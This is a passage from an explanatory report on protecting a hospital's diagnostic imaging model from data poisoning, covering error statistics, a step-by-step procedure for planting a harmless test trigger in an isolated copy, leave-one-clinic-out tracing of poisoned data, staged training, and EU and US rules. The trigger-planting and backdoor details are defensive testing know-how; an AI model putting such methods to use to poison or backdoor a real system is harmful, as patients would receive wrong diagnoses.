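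Small groups make that limit hard to enforce. With 140 test scans from children and an error rate of 10%, the 95% confidence interval is about five percentage points either way. The hospital would need around 860 scans to narrow it to two points either way. If it can't collect that many, it could require a radiologist to read every child's scan.

### Measuring ordinary error

The error rates in the rule should come from external validation, but even a good test leaves a lot of uncertainty. If separate samples of 1,000 scans gave error rates of 10% and 7%, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would be about 0.6 to 5.4 percentage points. The cost ratio at which freezing becomes worthwhile would then range from about 500 to 4,900. Testing both models on the same scans usually narrows the range, because they tend to get the same difficult cases wrong.

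If a radiologist reviews only the scans the model is unsure about, the hospital should also check calibration, which is whether the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Among scans it calls "normal" with 90% confidence, about 90% should be normal. Phuntsho and colleagues found evidence on calibration or uncertainty in only 10 of the 705 medical imaging studies they reviewed. Even a model that is well calibrated on clean scans may give a confident wrong answer on a triggered one, so the review could miss an attack.

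### Planting a harmless test trigger

The hospital can estimate s by attacking a copy of its own system:

1. Copy the whole training pipeline to a computer that can't send models or data to the clinical system. Use only verified scans, so that unknown poison can't affect the result.
2. Choose a pattern that never appears on real scans, such as a tiny chequerboard, and make "pneumonia" the target label. If a test model escaped by mistake, the trigger would then cause a false alarm instead of a missed case.
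3. Add the pattern to 10, 30, 100 and 300 normal scans, relabel them as pneumonia, and train a model on each version of the data with every method under consideration.
4. Put the pattern on normal scans that were not used for training, and count how many each model calls "pneumonia".
5. Subtract the rate for a model trained without the poison. If the poisoned model gives the target answer on 68% of triggered scans and the clean model does so on 8%, then s is 0.60.
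6. Record the results, then delete the altered scans and every model trained on them.

The hospital should also test two other triggers, a faint pattern over the whole image and a pattern that varies between images, since frozen and updated backbones may respond differently to them. It should repeat the main test with "normal" as the target, because one direction may be easier to learn than the other.

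Each test also needs several random seeds, because Pallakonda and colleagues saw success rates vary widely with the seed alone. With three triggers, four amounts of poison, five seeds and two methods, the hospital would need 120 training runs. The 60 runs with a frozen backbone would be quick, because the hospital could compute the features of the clean scans once and reuse them. For the worst-case rule, it should use the highest success rate, not the average.

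A similar test can estimate r. The hospital plants a trigger in a copy of the backbone, adapts the copy with verified scans, and measures how often the trigger still works. This takes more skill, and fine-tuning might remove an ordinary trigger but not one designed to survive it.

A high success rate shows that a method is vulnerable, but a low one doesn't show that it is safe, because a real attacker may find a better trigger than any the hospital tries. The test also can't measure p, the chance that someone has poisoned the data, so the hospital has to judge that from what it knows about its contributors. For example, if each of the eight clinics independently had a 0.64% chance of sending poisoned scans, the chance that at least one did would be about 5%.

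### Leaving out one contributor at a time

NIST describes an older defence that tests each training sample and drops it if adding it lowers accuracy. This would be a poor way to find a backdoor, because triggered samples hardly affect clean accuracy, and it could require thousands of extra training runs. Leaving out a whole clinic at a time takes only eight runs, and the hospital can compare the models' individual answers as well as their accuracy.

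Suppose staff notice a small white square on several scans that the software wrongly classified as "normal". They add the square to 400 verified pneumonia scans and test all eight models. Seven classify about 90% of the scans as "normal", but the model trained without clinic 6 does so for only 13%, so the trigger almost certainly came from clinic 6. Staff can make the same comparison for a group of patients, such as children, by checking whether the group's error rate falls when one clinic's scans are left out of training.

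If two clinics supplied the same trigger, leaving out only one of them might change nothing. The hospital could then leave out each possible pair in turn, which would take another 28 runs. All of these tests require a record of who supplied each scan. NIST uses the term poison forensics for tracing the source of an attack after it is discovered, and notes that this can add a layer of protection when other defences have failed.

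These tests also show how much each clinic contributes. In the invented learning curves, leaving out one clinic's 750 scans raises the error by about 0.02 points with linear probing and 0.08 points with full fine-tuning. A test set of 1,000 scans is too small to measure these differences. If the hospital has doubts about a clinic and sees no benefit from its data, it should leave that data out, unless the clinic has a kind of patient missing from the other data.

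### Using verified data first

Besides freezing the model or updating it on all 10,000 scans, the hospital can use staged training, because it has 4,000 verified scans of its own. It updates the backbone on those scans, freezes it, and then trains a new head on all 10,000, so the other 6,000 influence only the head.

The next table adds this method and a simpler one that leaves out the outside scans. Its figures are based on the assumptions that a backbone that is updated and then frozen resists learned triggers as well as the original did, and that updating on 4,000 scans weakens an inherited trigger as much as updating on 10,000.

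| Method | Ordinary error | Chance that a triggered scan gets the attacker's answer | Worst success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze, and train the head on all scans | 10.0% | 0.0395 | 95% |
| Update on all scans | 7.0% | 0.0505 | 95% |
| Update on verified scans, then train the head on all scans | 8.4% | 0.0330 | 60% |
| Update on verified scans only | 8.5% | 0.0030 | 30% |

The original frozen option is now worse than both new ones on every measure. If one scan in 1,000 carries a trigger, updating on all the scans has the lowest expected loss as long as a triggered error is less than about 320 times as bad as an ordinary one. If it is worse than that, the hospital should update on verified scans only.

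Staged training is never the best option here, because the outside scans reduce its error by only 0.1 points. They would help more if they came from patients the hospital rarely sees. If they lowered the error to 7.3%, staged training would have the lowest expected loss for cost ratios between about 170 and 400.

These results depend on having plenty of verified data. In the invented learning curves, full fine-tuning on only 500 verified scans has an error of 26%, compared with 14% for linear probing. Adding the 6,000 outside scans would cut linear probing's error to 10.3%. A hospital with so few verified scans has good reason to freeze the backbone and use the outside scans, after checking as many of them as it can.

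In staged training, the hospital also has to keep the outside scans from influencing the backbone at all. It shouldn't use them to choose the learning rate or decide when to stop updating. It should also check for batch normalisation, which keeps running averages of the features. These averages can change while the head trains, even if the weights are frozen, so the hospital must freeze them too.

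Updating the backbone on private data would also leave the attacker without an exact copy of it. This could make feature collisions less reliable, depending on how far the features moved, but it would do little against visible patches.

NIST mentions another compromise, differential privacy, which limits how much any one training sample can affect the finished model. It was designed to protect personal information, but it also limits the effect of each poisoned sample. It can reduce accuracy, so the hospital would need to measure the resulting model's error rate and the attack success rate, as it would for any other method.

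### What official texts require

European and US official texts recognise poisoning as a risk, but none of those discussed here specifies whether a hospital should freeze or update a backbone. The most direct legal requirement is in the European Union's AI Act, as set out in the European Commission's *Article 15*. High-risk AI systems must have appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Where appropriate, they must include "measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks" on training data or on pretrained components. These two kinds of attack correspond to learned and inherited triggers respectively.

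Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires security measures that suit the circumstances and the risks, but it doesn't set a maximum attack success rate or prescribe a test. A provider could therefore justify its measures using expected loss and a worst-case limit. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes criteria for matching the Act's requirements to the severity and uncertainty of the risks. Providers must also declare the system's accuracy in its instructions, but that figure doesn't replace a test for triggers.

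*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and until 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems covered by the product laws in Annex I. Those product laws include the rules on medical devices, so the later date would normally apply to diagnostic software that needs an independent assessment before sale. A mapping agency's land-cover model may not count as high-risk.

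The amendment could also narrow what Article 15 requires of medical devices. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where product law already gives equal or better protection, and it may limit the Act's requirements in those cases. Systems already in use before the high-risk rules apply are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A supplier that later switched from a frozen to an updated backbone would need to check whether the switch counts as a significant change.

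Technical standards are also incomplete. A system that meets the EU's harmonised standards is presumed to comply with the corresponding requirements. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, lists only one of these standards, on quality management, as published and the others as still in development.

In the United States, NIST's voluntary guidance on attacks against machine learning, AI 100-2, suggests controlling access to training data, recording where the data came from, and checking that nobody has altered it. It also calls protection against poisoned models from suppliers "a critical open problem", so following its advice wouldn't rule out an inherited trigger.

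The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) draft guidance for medical devices that use AI, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), is marked as nonbinding and not for implementation. It lists data poisoning among the threats to these devices, according to Hunton's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices*. Taylor (2026) reported on 2 October in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalising the draft was among the agency's top priorities for the next 12 months.

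The FDA's general guidance on device security, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), is final. It recommends how manufacturers should design and label devices and what security documents they should submit before sale. Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026) points out that these recommendations are also nonbinding.

Manufacturers may still have to answer questions about poisoning. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* reports a dramatic increase in the FDA's security questions about AI devices, including questions on data poisoning. Some of the questions concerned products that don't connect to the internet. This is one law firm's experience, but such questions make sense because a model can learn a trigger during training even if the device never goes online.

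Abtahi and colleagues note that regulators rarely require tests of how well medical AI withstands deliberate attacks. A hospital or its supplier could still keep the results of the planted-trigger tests, the error rates for each patient group, the source of every scan and the backbone's checksum. It should also record its estimates of p, h and q, and the reasons for them, so that it can repeat the calculation when it adds a clinic or changes the backbone.
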